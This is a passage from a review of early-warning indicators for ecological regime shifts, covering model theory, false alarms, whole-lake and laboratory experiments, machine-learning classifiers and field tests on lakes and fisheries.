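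The speed of change also affects the indicators when the shift does come from a bifurcation. *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions* (2016) drove simulated populations to extinction at different speeds. Faster change gave stronger signals in records of equal length. But populations under slower change survived longer and left longer records, and slower change generally gave stronger signals when the analysis used the full records.

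### Signals that the measurements miss

A system can approach a fold bifurcation slowly and still give no early warning. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, modelled a predator that eats only the adults of its prey. They raised the predators' death rate in small steps until the predators collapsed at about 0.553. They added noise by randomly varying the death rates, and ran the model for 60,000 time units at each step, which gave a far longer record than any ecologist could expect to collect.

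Neither the predator population nor the adult prey population showed a warning signal. The juvenile prey population did when noise affected only juveniles or affected all three populations independently. (The summary by Boettiger and colleagues omits the second case.) When noise affected only adults, or affected all three populations in step, no population showed a signal and autocorrelation fell as the collapse approached.

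Whether a warning appears depends on the direction in which noise pushes the system away from its stable state. A system with three variables has three recovery rates, one for each direction, or eigenvector. Only one of these rates goes to zero at the fold, and in this model its direction is almost entirely a change in juvenile numbers. Noise in the adults pushes the system in the other directions, where recovery becomes faster as the collapse nears. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that people who monitor fish stocks often count only the older fish, so they could miss the one population that shows the signal. They found three silent collapses in published models, which suggests that the problem is not extremely rare, but they leave open how common it is in nature.

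*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* analyses a milder case, in which the measured variable mixes the weakening direction with a stable one. If the two fluctuate independently, their variances add. Suppose that readings in the fold example include a stable component with a variance of 0.025. As $\mu$ falls from 1 to 0.04, the total variance rises from 0.0275 to 0.0375, an increase of 36%, compared with 400% without the stable component. An alarm set to go off when the variance is 50% above its starting value would do so at $\mu \approx 0.024$ instead of $\mu \approx 0.44$.

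The stable component also makes the fold look farther away than it is. In the fold example, the variance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\mu}$, so an analyst can estimate $\mu$ from it. At $\mu = 0.04$, an analyst who didn't know about the stable component would estimate $\mu$ as 0.54. In theory the signal always appears eventually, unless the measured variable has no component in the weakening direction. But it may appear so late that random fluctuations tip the system first, so a flat indicator is poor evidence of safety. Systems with many dimensions have more stable directions that can mix into the measured variable, and it is not obvious which variable to measure.

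Inertia and correlated noise also change the signal. If an object moves with strong friction, the autocorrelation of its position is close to 1 long before the fold, which leaves little room for a rise. Weak friction widens the range before the fold in which noise tips the system too soon for anyone to compute the indicators. Noise correlated in time makes the variance rise more steeply towards the fold, but it also makes successive readings more alike, so the analyst needs a longer window to estimate the variance equally well. The smaller rise under uncorrelated noise may therefore be easier to detect.

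In other systems, the shift comes from a different kind of threshold. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of a population that fluctuates chaotically under predation and dies out once predation passes a certain level. Its variance falls as predation approaches that level. They also describe models of dryland vegetation in which a local disturbance spreads from patch to patch across the whole landscape once rainfall passes a threshold called the Maxwell point. This threshold can be far from the rainfall at which a single patch would collapse by itself, so no patch has to become slower to recover beforehand.

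### Slowing without a regime shift

Recovery can also slow in a system that has no abrupt shift ahead. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, tested this with a model of grazing:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = V\left(1 - \frac{V}{K}\right) - \frac{cV^2}{V^2 + 1}$$

$V$ is the amount of vegetation, $K$ is the most that the land can carry and $c$ is the grazing pressure. With $K = 10$, the vegetation collapses at a fold when $c$ reaches about 2.6. With $K = 2$ there is no bifurcation, and the vegetation declines smoothly, from 2 without grazing to 1 at $c = 1$ and 0.47 at $c = 2$. Recovery still slows at first, with its rate going from −1 without grazing to −0.5 at $c = 1$, and then speeds up again. With constant noise, the variance doubles over the same range, from no grazing to $c = 1$. An analyst whose record ended at $c = 1$ would see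 the slowing but could not tell from it that no collapse was coming.

In their simulations, Kéfi and colleagues found that both indicators rose before the smooth decline, though less steeply than before a fold. The indicators also rose before other bifurcations that involve no jump, such as a Hopf bifurcation, at which a steady population starts to oscillate. The indicators alone therefore cannot be used to tell what kind of change is coming. Kéfi and colleagues still think they are useful as a sign that a system is becoming more sensitive to disturbance. They suggest also looking at the state itself, since a population on its way to a gradual extinction visibly dwindles, and one close to a Hopf bifurcation oscillates after each disturbance. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signals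 although they have no critical transition.

A system can also approach a fold and stop before reaching it. In the two-state system of Ashwin and colleagues, the lower state disappears if $c$ levels off at 3 but survives if it levels off at 1.9, and recovery slows in both cases. Extrapolating the trend therefore assumes that $c$ will keep rising as before. Ashwin and colleagues propose predicting shifts only within a fixed period, which makes the forecast testable. They also say that a skilful warning requires, among other things, a reliable estimate of how far the trend will hold.

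Correlated noise can imitate the approach to a fold. If each disturbance itself fades at a rate $\beta$, the lag-1 autocorrelation at a sampling interval $\Delta t$ is

$$\rho_1 = \frac{|\lambda|\,e^{-\beta\Delta t} - \beta\,e^{-|\lambda|\Delta t}}{|\lambda| - \beta}$$

In the fold example at $\mu = 1$, the autocorrelation is 0.37 with uncorrelated noise, 0.60 with $\beta = 4$, and 0.92 with more persistent disturbances ($\beta = 0.5$). The last value is higher than the 0.82 that uncorrelated noise gives at $\mu = 0.04$, although the system's recovery rate at $\mu = 1$ has not changed. If the weather affecting a lake became more persistent over the years, autocorrelation could rise without any loss of stability.

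Chekroun and Lucarini describe a false alarm in which neither the noise nor any recovery rate changes. A simple pair of variables shows the principle:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \kappa y + \text{noise}, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -2y + \text{noise}$$

The recovery rates are −1 and −2 whatever the value of $\kappa$. But $y$ drives $x$ more strongly when $\kappa$ is larger, so a disturbance of $y$ grows into a larger one in $x$ before both fade. If $\kappa$ goes from 0 to 10 and the two noises are equally strong, the variance of $x$ becomes 18 times as large, and the autocorrelation of $x$ at intervals of 0.5 rises from 0.61 to 0.83. In Chekroun and Lucarini's more extreme example, the variance rises about a thousandfold and the autocorrelation climbs to 0.9997, which looks worse than the record of a system that really is nearing a fold.

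### The prosecutor's fallacy

Researchers often test indicators on historical records they chose because a shift took place, such as records of ancient climate shifts. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argue that this choice biases the test. They compare it to *People v. Collins*, in which the California Supreme Court reversed a conviction in 1968. An expert witness had put the chance that a random person would match the victim's description at less than 1 in 12 million. That was not the chance that the defendant, who matched, was innocent, because several people in a large city may match. Similarly, even if indicators often rise before a collapse, a system with a rising indicator may still be unlikely to collapse.

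To measure the bias, Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that hover around 500 animals and die out if they fall below about 250. Births and deaths were random, but every parameter stayed constant, so no bifurcation was approaching. Over 50,000 time units, 266 populations collapsed by chance. For each collapse, Boettiger and Hastings took the 500 time points before it, ending while the population was still above the threshold. They computed variance and autocorrelation in windows half as long as this record and measured the trends with Kendall's τ. τ tended to be higher than in a random sample of all the simulations. Warning signals therefore seemed to precede many of the collapses, although no parameter had changed. A second population model gave a similar bias.

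The bias arises because births and deaths keep pulling the population back toward 500, so when it does fall to 250, it usually gets there through a quick run of losses rather than a slow drift. In such a run, consecutive readings are similar and far from the average, which raises both autocorrelation and variance in the last windows. The ecologist John Drake argued that this pattern could help forecast chance shifts.

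In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) replied by simulating a system that has only one stable state and so cannot shift to another. They selected the runs in which it strayed at least 3.6 standard deviations from that state. The values of τ before these excursions were again skewed upwards. The pattern therefore accompanies any large excursion, even one from which the system returns. The pattern would also leave little time to act. The average wait for an excursion grows exponentially with the square of its size, but its duration grows only with the logarithm of its size.

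Experiments with many replicates avoid the fallacy if researchers analyse every replicate, including those that did not collapse. Fitting a model can also help. Boettiger and Hastings fitted each of the 266 records with a model that includes a parameter for movement towards a fold, and no estimate of that parameter differed from zero. They caution that the bias can still affect this method.

### Methods that use more information

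Several newer methods estimate more about a system than a single variance or autocorrelation. Hobden, Ritchie and Ashwin (2026), in *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression*, measure several variables at once and predict each from the previous values of all of them:

$$X_{n+1} = c + A X_n + \xi_n$$

$X_n$ is the list of measurements at step $n$, $c$ is a list of constants, $\xi_n$ is noise, and $A$ is a matrix that the analyst estimates from the data. For each eigenvalue $a$ of $A$, $\ln(a)/\Delta t$ estimates one of the system's recovery rates. With a single variable, this is the usual calculation from lag-1 autocorrelation.

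The benefit is clearest in their example of a singular Hopf bifurcation, in which a fast and a slow variable lose stability together and the system jumps into large oscillations. The control parameter falls from 0.4 to the bifurcation at zero. The two recovery rates are −0.8 and −127 when the parameter is 0.4, and −2 and −50 when it is 0.2. The rate closest to zero normally shows how stable a system is, but here it wrongly suggests that the system is becoming safer. The other rate reveals the danger by moving rapidly toward zero. The two rates meet at −10 when the parameter is about 0.09, and both approach zero only after that. Lag-1 autocorrelation is misleading in the same way as the first rate, while vector autoregression shows the rapid change in the second.

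For an ordinary fold, Hobden and colleagues found that autocorrelation did about as well, provided they computed it for the right variable. Vector autoregression removes some of the guesswork in choosing that variable, but it requires records of several variables and has so far been shown to work on simulated systems with two variables.

Chekroun and Lucarini start from the full spectrum of a system's decay rates and examine how strongly each contributes to the measured variable. To guard against the false alarm from coupled variables, they multiply the slowest recovery rate by the variance and divide by a measure of how fast noise supplies that variance. They prove that the resulting index cannot exceed 1 in a reversible system, one whose fluctuations look statistically the same forwards and backwards in time. A value above 1 shows that the interaction between variables is inflating the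 variance. For the variable $x$ in the pair above, the index is 1 when $\kappa = 0$ and about 18 when $\kappa = 10$. They also estimate the recovery rate within a state separately from the rate of escape, which makes it possible to track the risk of a noise-induced shift as well as the approach to a bifurcation.

For systems that never settle, analysts need a reference other than a stable state. In *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems*, Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues (2026) simulated a system that seasonal forcing pushes back and forth between two states, until the forcing becomes too weak and the jumps stop. Measuring how much of a disturbance remains from one cycle to the next gave no useful warning, because almost nothing remains after a slow cycle, even when the jumps are about to stop. The timing of the jumps gave the best warning. As the forcing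 weakens, it takes longer in each cycle to reach the level needed for a jump, so the jumps move closer to the seasonal peak and their timing varies more.

Indicators for noise-induced shifts have to track the barrier between states or the system's excursions toward or across it. Dakos, van Nes and Scheffer (2013), in *Flickering as an early warning signal*, recommend looking for flickering where strong noise tends to shift systems while they are still far from any bifurcation. Flickering shows that the system can already reach the other state, which is useful if a lasting shift is still some way off, but it gives no warning if the first crossing lasts.

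*Landscape quantifies the intermediate state and transition dynamics in ecological networks* (2024) proposes the height of the barrier as an indicator, in a model of plants and their pollinators. In the fold example, the barrier becomes 125 times lower as $\mu$ falls from 1 to 0.04, while the recovery rate falls only fivefold, so barrier height is a far more sensitive measure of the risk. But computing it requires a good model of the system, including states the system may not have visited yet. In the paper's simulated collapse, the network stayed in its healthy state until that state disappeared, so the simulation did not test the indicator on a shift caused by noise alone.

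## Controlled tests in lakes, laboratories and simulations

Experimenters who push a system towards a shift can avoid the prosecutor's fallacy, because they know when the push began and can use an undisturbed control to measure how often the indicators rise without a push. Researchers have run such tests on whole lakes, small organisms in the laboratory and simulated systems.

### Bass in Peter Lake

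Peter Lake and Paul Lake are neighbours with the same weather. In 2008 small plankton-eating fish dominated Peter Lake, while Paul Lake had a large population of adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment that aimed to make Peter Lake's food web more like Paul Lake's. Peter Lake already had 39 adult bass, and the researchers added 12 in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and 15 more in July 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held nearly 1,300 young ones.

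As the young bass grew, they ate the small fish or drove them into shoals near the shore. Larger water fleas became more common in the open water, and the amounts of algae and the zooplankton that graze on them began to swing widely. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of zooplankton and chlorophyll.

Floating sensors recorded chlorophyll every five minutes, and Carpenter and colleagues computed most of their indicators from daily values in 28-day windows. In Peter Lake, variance was high for most of summer 2009 and early summer 2010. Lag-1 autocorrelation was close to 1 from about the end of June to early August 2009, and again until late July 2010. The balance had already shifted from fast to slow fluctuations in late 2008. *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss* (Pace, 2017) reports no warnings in Paul Lake during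 the bass additions.

These signs came more than a year before the food web had finished changing, but after the change had begun. The small fish were declining throughout the study, and Carpenter and colleagues write that the warnings were discernible "while a transition was underway". An alarm in July 2009 would have caught this slow shift early enough to be useful.

The experiment also had conditions that favored the indicators, with a slow push, frequent sampling and a control lake next door. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter describes the result as a validated warning system, but one that needs intense and continuous monitoring. A statistical test found nonlinear dynamics in Peter Lake and none in Paul Lake, but the precise mechanism remains unknown and may not have been a fold bifurcation.

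### Fertilizing lakes until they bloom

The same group also pushed lakes towards blooms of cyanobacteria by adding nitrogen and phosphorus. *Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments* (2018) covers six of these experiments, five of which produced a bloom. The researchers tracked the standard deviation and autocorrelation of algal pigments and dissolved oxygen. They raised an alarm when an indicator differed substantially from its value in an unfertilized lake, so that a heatwave or storm affecting both lakes would not trigger it.

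At least one indicator gave a warning before the chlorophyll peak in every case, between 1 and 57 days ahead. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017), an earlier account of the experiments, reports warnings in all but one case, with more warnings before larger blooms. Pace likewise found few alarms before weak blooms. Requiring a warning from only one of several indicators is a generous standard, and one day is too short to do much. Only one fertilized lake failed to bloom, so the six additions also give little idea of how often the alarm would be wrong.

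In another experiment, Pace, Carpenter and their colleagues used the indicators to decide when to stop fertilizing a lake. They gradually added nutrients to Peter Lake, left a second lake alone and fertilized a third throughout. They stopped fertilizing Peter Lake when its indicators crossed alarm thresholds set in advance. According to the University of Virginia, algal growth quickly declined until conditions resembled those in the unfertilized lake, while a large bloom formed in the lake still being fertilized. The university gives the lead time as more than two weeks. Carpenter told WPR, a Wisconsin broadcaster, that it was two to about six weeks, compared with a few days for earlier forecasts.

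This is the best evidence that someone can act on a warning in time. It is weaker evidence that the lake was about to cross a threshold. Algae need nutrients, so cutting the supply should reduce algae whether or not there is a bifurcation. In *Long-term studies and reproducibility*, Pace, Carpenter and Wilkinson review 33 years at Peter Lake, including nine in which they added nutrients. In seven of those nine years, average seasonal chlorophyll rose in proportion to the rate of nutrient loading. A lake without alternative stable states would be expected to respond this way, although a seasonal average can hide an abrupt bloom. The quick recovery also contrasts with Lake Veluwe, which stayed murky for years after managers cut the phosphorus.

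The researchers later pooled records from years with and without added nutrients to compare correct alarms with false ones. Alarms from the standard deviation were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent when a lake was heading for a bloom as when it was not. Autocorrelation gave far fewer alarms, and its correct alarms were no more frequent than its false ones for any variable. This fits poorly with the theory, which predicts that both indicators rise together. One possible explanation is that the standard deviation rises partly because there are more algae to fluctuate. In the bass experiment, Carpenter and colleagues checked for this by dividing the standard deviation by the mean, and the ratio was still high.

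Spatial indicators have had mixed results too. In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) mapped a fertilized lake and found that variance and correlation across its surface changed before the bloom. They found no discernible change in an unfertilized lake. In a later fertilization, spatial indicators gave little or no warning. They varied so much from one survey to the next that the two lakes' values overlapped heavily.

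### Water fleas, cyanobacteria and yeast

Laboratory populations are small enough to replicate, so results depend less on the history of a single lake. In 2010 John Drake and Blaine Griffen reported an experiment with the water flea *Daphnia magna*. They kept some populations on constant food and gradually reduced the food of others until those populations died out. The populations that died out had passed a transcritical bifurcation, where the equilibrium with living animals meets the equilibrium at zero and the two exchange stability. At this type of bifurcation, the population dwindles towards zero instead of dropping from a high level.

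Drake and Griffen followed four indicators: the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), autocorrelation, skewness and spatial correlation. All four showed the approach of the bifurcation, as early as 110 days (about eight generations) before it. The populations on constant food did not show the same pattern. The indicators did worse without these controls as a baseline, because the populations were still settling when the experiment began, which also changed the statistics.

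The 110-day figure comes from comparing groups of populations, which is easier than judging a single population. In *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026) scored indicators on short, sparse records from the same experiment. The trend in variance had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. A signal that is clear across many replicates can therefore be nearly useless for judging one population from a few readings.

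In 2012 Annelies Veraart and colleagues measured recovery directly in cyanobacteria under light stress. Strong light harms the cells, but in a dense culture they shade one another. If the culture thins, each cell receives more light and the culture thins further, so the population collapses once the light passes a critical level. The researchers diluted the culture slightly and timed its recovery at different distances from that level. As the culture approached collapse, recovery slowed over a wide range of conditions and the autocorrelation of its natural fluctuations rose. Chance fluctuations made the moment of collapse unpredictable, so the researchers gave no lead time and suggested using the indicators to rank systems from resilient to fragile.

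Lei Dai and colleagues, also in 2012, tested warning signals in budding yeast. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls and share the resulting sugars, so a sparse population cannot feed itself. Each day the researchers moved a small fraction of every population into fresh food, and the smaller the fraction, the closer the population was to collapse. By running replicates at many dilutions, they mapped the stable population density and the unstable one below which a population dies out. Near the fold, fluctuations in density became larger and lasted longer, and populations were more vulnerable to disturbance. The experiment shows how these signals change with distance from the fold, but not how many days remain before collapse, which would depend on how fast conditions were deteriorating.

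The yeast experiment matches the theory most closely because the researchers located the fold and then measured fluctuations as the yeast population approached it. In the lake studies, researchers had to infer the threshold from the outcome.

### Classifiers trained on simulated shifts

A simulation can produce hundreds of thousands of shifts, enough to train a neural network to recognise an approaching one from the whole record. In 2021 Thomas Bury and colleagues trained such a classifier on simulations of randomly generated systems with two variables. Each variable's rate of change was a sum of up to ten terms, such as $x$, $xy$ and $y^3$, with random coefficients, half of which were set to zero. They kept only the systems that settled to an equilibrium. Software then varied one coefficient to find the bifurcation, the value at which the equilibrium lost its stability. A simulation with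 noise moved the coefficient slowly to that value and stopped there. In the comparison runs, the system did not approach a bifurcation.

The classifier takes the detrended record of one variable and returns the probabilities of a fold, a Hopf bifurcation, a transcritical bifurcation and no bifurcation. The centre manifold theorem implies that different systems behave like one of a few prototypes near a bifurcation, so a network that has learned these prototypes from random equations may also recognise them in a real system such as a lake.

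TipPFN, the model that Sevinchan and colleagues released in 2026, starts from the same kind of random system but embeds it in a network of 14 further variables with random connections. The model sees between 1 and 16 variables of the whole. Instead of naming a type of bifurcation, it predicts how much of the way to the bifurcation remains:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mu_c - \mu}{\mu_c - \mu_0}$$

Here $\mu$ is the control parameter, $\mu_0$ its starting value and $\mu_c$ its value at the bifurcation. $\Lambda$ is 1 at the start and 0 at the bifurcation. In the fold example, where $\mu$ falls from 1 to 0, $\Lambda$ is 0.25 when $\mu = 0.25$. The model returns a range of likely values of $\Lambda$ for the present and for later times.

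TipPFN can also take in earlier episodes from the same system, each labelled with the true value of $\Lambda$ throughout. It compares the new record with these examples without retraining, which is known as in-context learning. Sevinchan and colleagues trained it on about 3.7 million tasks, each with zero to three example episodes.

The tests of TipPFN used simulated systems and recorded data, with windows of at most 128 readings that ended before the shift. Some comparison cases moved towards a bifurcation without reaching it, which made the test harder than separating change from no change. With two example episodes, TipPFN had an average AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.60 for Bury's classifier and 0.57 for the variance trend.

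### A leak in the benchmark

Much of TipPFN's lead came from a flaw in the test that Sevinchan and colleagues themselves report. In the simulations, the 14 extra variables responded to the control parameter and to $\Lambda$, the quantity that the model has to predict. A linear regression on those variables explained well over 90% of the variation in $\Lambda$ in a typical system. Bury's classifier and the variance trend had no access to this information because they used only one variable of the original system.

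Sevinchan and colleagues then regenerated the simulated tests so that the extra variables responded only to the system's state. TipPFN's average fell from 0.84 to 0.64, against 0.61 for Bury's classifier and 0.60 for the variance trend. Averaging their scores within each group of systems shows where the losses occurred:

| Test systems | TipPFN, original test | TipPFN, leak removed | Variance trend, leak removed | Bury's classifier, leak removed |
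|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random systems like those in training (3) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| More realistic models with a bifurcation (5) | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Models with rate-induced shifts (4) | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Recorded data (3) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

TipPFN is still clearly better on systems like those it was trained on. On the more realistic models it is slightly worse than the variance trend, which scored 0.99 on a harvesting model with a fold. All three methods do worse than guessing on rate-induced shifts, but that result is confounded because the new simulations also changed the safe cases. When Sevinchan and colleagues placed the windows in the safe cases at matching times, TipPFN averaged 0.65 overall and Bury's classifier averaged 0.64.

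TipPFN was trained on data with the leak, so these scores show how much it relied on the extra information. A version trained without the leak might do better. Sevinchan and colleagues also point out that people often know something about the control parameter. A lake manager, for instance, can measure the nutrient load, and a method that uses this measurement has a fair advantage over one that doesn't.

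Example episodes are harder to obtain. They suit systems that shift repeatedly, such as an engine that an engineer can run to instability many times. For a system that has never shifted, the relevant score is the one without examples. TipPFN averaged 0.59 without examples once the leak was removed, about the same as the variance trend. On the water-flea records, it scored 0.50 without examples and 0.83 with two. The examples also have to come from the system being predicted, since episodes from a different random version of the same model lowered TipPFN's scores.

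The other recorded data were brain activity before epileptic seizures and pressure oscillations in a laboratory combustor. In the standard test, every method performed close to chance on both, although TipPFN improved on the combustor when its examples were episodes that ended in a transition. Sevinchan and colleagues also ran TipPFN without examples on single historical records. It signalled instability two minutes before a 1996 power blackout in western North America became apparent, and its estimate for a cyanobacteria collapse was about a week off. Both records are known to end in a collapse, so they cannot be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

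### Detecting flickering

Bury's classifier learned from systems that approach a bifurcation under mild noise. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, trained a similar network to detect flickering between two states. They generated 2,000 records in which the control parameter moved to its critical value and 2,000 in which it stayed fixed. The equations behind the records were random polynomials of up to the seventh degree, and the network took both the raw record and its rolling variance as input.

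The test used six systems that were not in the classifier's training data, with 300 simulations of each under two conditions. In one, the system flickered as it approached a shift. In the other, the control parameter stayed constant and the noise grew stronger and then weaker during the middle third of the record. Variance rises in both conditions, and its AUC as an indicator was about 0.5 for most of the systems. The classifier scored much higher on all six, which is good evidence that it had learned something about switching between states that variance does not capture. However, all six were single-variable equations with uncorrelated noise, so they were fairly close to the training data.

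The classifier detected flickering in three of five real records. Two were records of the body temperature of dormice entering hibernation, and the third was a sediment record of the drying of northern Africa several thousand years ago. It failed to detect flickering in two other dormouse records. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues describe these failures as missed detections in one place and as a sign of specificity in another, but they are misses because both records contain flickering. The classifier may have missed it because the temperature spikes were spaced differently from those in its training data.

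### Using variance alone

Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, takes a simpler approach that needs no training data. Variance near a bifurcation should rise along a particular curve:

$$V(u) = a\,(u_c - u)^{-\gamma} + b$$

Here $u$ is the control parameter, which rises towards the bifurcation at $u_c$. In theory $\gamma$ is ½ for a fold and 1 for a Hopf or transcritical bifurcation. The method, called TIPMOC, fits both this curve and a straight line to the variances measured so far. It scores each fit, penalising extra parameters, and raises an alarm when the curve is clearly better at three successive values of $u$. The fitted $u_c$ is the forecast of where the shift will occur.

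Masuda tested TIPMOC with 100 simulations of each system, measuring the variance from 100 readings at each of up to 50 values of the control parameter. TIPMOC detected 93% to 100% of the approaching bifurcations and raised no false alarms in two systems without one. The first was the smooth version of the grazing model that Kéfi and colleagues had used to show slowing without a collapse. The second was a stable system whose variance grew steadily because its noise grew. An analyst relying on Kendall's τ would have been misled by the second system, where τ averaged 0.87, higher than in any system with a bifurcation.

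Forecasts of where the shift would occur were less reliable. Depending on the system, 21% to 91% of them were off by no more than 10% of the distance from the starting point to the bifurcation. Early alarms tended to place the bifurcation too near. When the noise was correlated in time and the analyst did not know how the control parameter was spaced, TIPMOC still detected 99% of the shifts but located only 32% of them that accurately.

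The absence of false alarms also may not extend to other kinds of noise. Masuda tested noise that rose steadily, which is easy to rule out as a warning because the straight line describes it exactly. He did not test noise that grew at an accelerating rate, which could produce a curve much like the one before a bifurcation. He also did not apply the method to real data, because experimental evidence that variance follows such a curve is still limited. The lake experiments showed only that standard deviations rose above those of a neighbouring lake, which is a weaker finding than a curve with a predictable shape.

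### When no one knows whether a shift is coming

The experiments show that living systems can slow down before a shift and that people can act on the signs, as Pace and his colleagues did when they stopped fertilizing a lake in time. In each case, though, the researchers had good reason to expect a shift because they were causing it. They also knew roughly which variable to watch and had a control or a baseline for comparison. Someone monitoring an unfamiliar system has to choose the variable, the threshold and the comparison without that knowledge.

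Experiments also fix how often shifts occur, because researchers fertilize a lake to make it bloom and benchmark designers choose how many simulated systems will tip. Outside the experiment, shifts may be much rarer. Suppose the pooled lake results hold elsewhere, and the best variable is 8.3 times as likely to trigger an alarm in a lake that is heading for a bloom as in one that isn't. If half of all lakes are heading for a bloom, 89% of alarms will be correct. If one lake in ten is, 48% will be correct, and if one in a hundred is, 8% will be. For the least informative variable, which has a ratio of 2.5, fewer than 3% of alarms will be correct when one lake in a hundred is heading for a bloom.

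## Field records from lakes, fisheries, climate and beehives

Monitoring programmes follow many lakes, seas and fish stocks that nobody is deliberately pushing towards a shift. Their records are long but coarse, often with one value a fortnight or a month, and few include a comparable system that stayed the same. Researchers have tested the indicators on hundreds of these records, with much weaker results than in the experiments.

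### Lakes and coastal waters

Shallow lakes should be the easiest case for early-warning indicators, because theory gives better reason to expect critical slowing down in them than in the other ecosystems that *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) reviews. The review also describes a lake whose sediments show that it flickered between clear and turbid water years before it became permanently turbid.

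*Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems* (Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues, 2016) tested the indicators on five lakes with well-documented shifts. The study used what ecologists knew about the cause of each shift to choose 14 quantities, such as water clarity or the amount of one kind of plankton. This gave 16 records that ended at a shift. The study looked for trends in four indicators in each record: autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness, and the strength of slow fluctuations relative to fast ones.

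Of the 64 trends, 36 went in the direction that theory predicts and 28 (44%) did not. Tossing a coin for each trend would give about 32 of each. At least one of the four indicators behaved as expected in 14 of the 16 records, whereas four coin tosses per record would give about 15. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in five records, compared with about four by coin toss. The comparison is rough because the indicators are related to one another, but the significance tests also gave the indicators little support. Only three of the 64 trends differed significantly from those in surrogate data at more than half of the window lengths that Gsell and colleagues tried.

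In Lake Veluwe, one of the five, the murkiness not caused by algae dropped abruptly in September 1995, as plants returned during the 1990s and held down the sediment. All four indicators had moved in the wrong direction before the drop.

Gsell and colleagues measured lead time by shortening the records one year at a time and repeating the analysis. Some signals were present more than ten years before the shift. In 17 instances, however, the trend was already present in the shortest record they analysed, which was three years long. Gsell and colleagues suggest that these lakes may have been unstable for a long time. The trends might also be common in lakes that never shift, but the study included no such lakes.

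Coarse sampling probably explains some of the failures. Plankton reproduce within days, so a monthly average blends several generations. The autocorrelation in many of the records was close to zero or negative. But the indicators performed no better on fortnightly records than on monthly ones.

Marten Scheffer, who led the 2009 review of early-warning signals, was not surprised by these results. He told Resource (2017), the magazine of Wageningen University, that nobody can ever predict a shift because coincidence plays a part in it. He still thought researchers could measure whether a system was losing vitality, a more modest claim that the tests on shift dates do not refute. He said his group now spoke of "indicators of resilience" to avoid misunderstandings.

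In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016) examined 126 records of plankton, fish and birds from six aquatic systems in Britain and the North Sea. The records averaged 39 years and were not chosen for ending in a shift. In each one, the researchers looked for turning points, where a population's trend changed between rising, falling and flat. They counted a signal as correct if a turning point followed within ten years.

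| Outcome | Variance (170 cases) | Autocorrelation (152 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal followed by a turning point | 9% | 13% |
| Signal without a turning point | 53% | 47% |
| Turning point without a signal | 38% | 40% |

Variance gave a signal before about one in five turning points, and only about 15% of its signals were correct. Autocorrelation did slightly better, with a signal before about one in four turning points and 21% of its signals correct. The timing of signals was significantly related to the timing of turning points in only two of the 35 records with turning points, which is about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% level.

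A turning point is a much milder event than a regime shift, though. A growing population passes one when it levels off, without necessarily losing any stability. Burthe and colleagues argue that the indicators should also rise before gradual transitions, as Kéfi and colleagues had shown in models. Even so, the Burthe study is better evidence of what happens when a manager applies the indicators to ordinary population counts than of how the indicators behave before a fold bifurcation.

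*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) used plankton records from nine lakes around the world to try to separate the shifts that the theory covers from other abrupt changes. A record qualified if total plankton changed abruptly both over time and when plotted against temperature and nutrients, and if its values clustered around two levels. Four records qualified: only the algae in Lakes Kinneret and Washington, and only the zooplankton in Lakes Kasumigaura and Monona. O'Brien and colleagues call the classification a best guess, because field data alone cannot establish the mechanism.

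This left 44 records that led up to a qualifying shift and 242 that did not. For each method, O'Brien and colleagues chose the way of removing trends and seasonal patterns that worked best on the lakes that shifted, which favored the indicators.

The best method combined several plankton records and used an expanding window, which adds each new value without dropping old ones. It triggered an alarm when the indicator rose well above its past average. This method was right 59% of the time with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but the margins of error on both figures include 50%. The traditional method, a rolling window on a single record, was right only 29% of the time with yearly data. Always answering "no shift" would have been right for 85% of the single records.

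O'Brien and colleagues also tested EWSNet, a neural network trained, like Bury's classifier, on simulated shifts. With monthly data, one version caught 92% of the records that led up to a shift but raised a false alarm on 80% of the others. A second version, trained on rescaled data, caught 12% and raised a false alarm on 23%. The first version raised an alarm on most records whether or not a shift followed, and the second did worse than guessing. EWSNet's developers recommend tuning it to each lake, but O'Brien and colleagues did not, because they wanted to know whether it worked without tuning.

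### Fisheries

In 2006 Chih-hao Hsieh and colleagues compared fished and unfished species in a 50-year survey of fish larvae off California. The numbers of fished species fluctuated more, even after allowing for differences in life history and abundance. The researchers thought this was probably because fishing removes older fish, leaving a younger population that is less able to withstand a bad year. The result links larger fluctuations to a stress that can end in collapse. It does not show that fluctuations grow before a collapse, because the study compared species with one another and did not try to predict when any of them would collapse.

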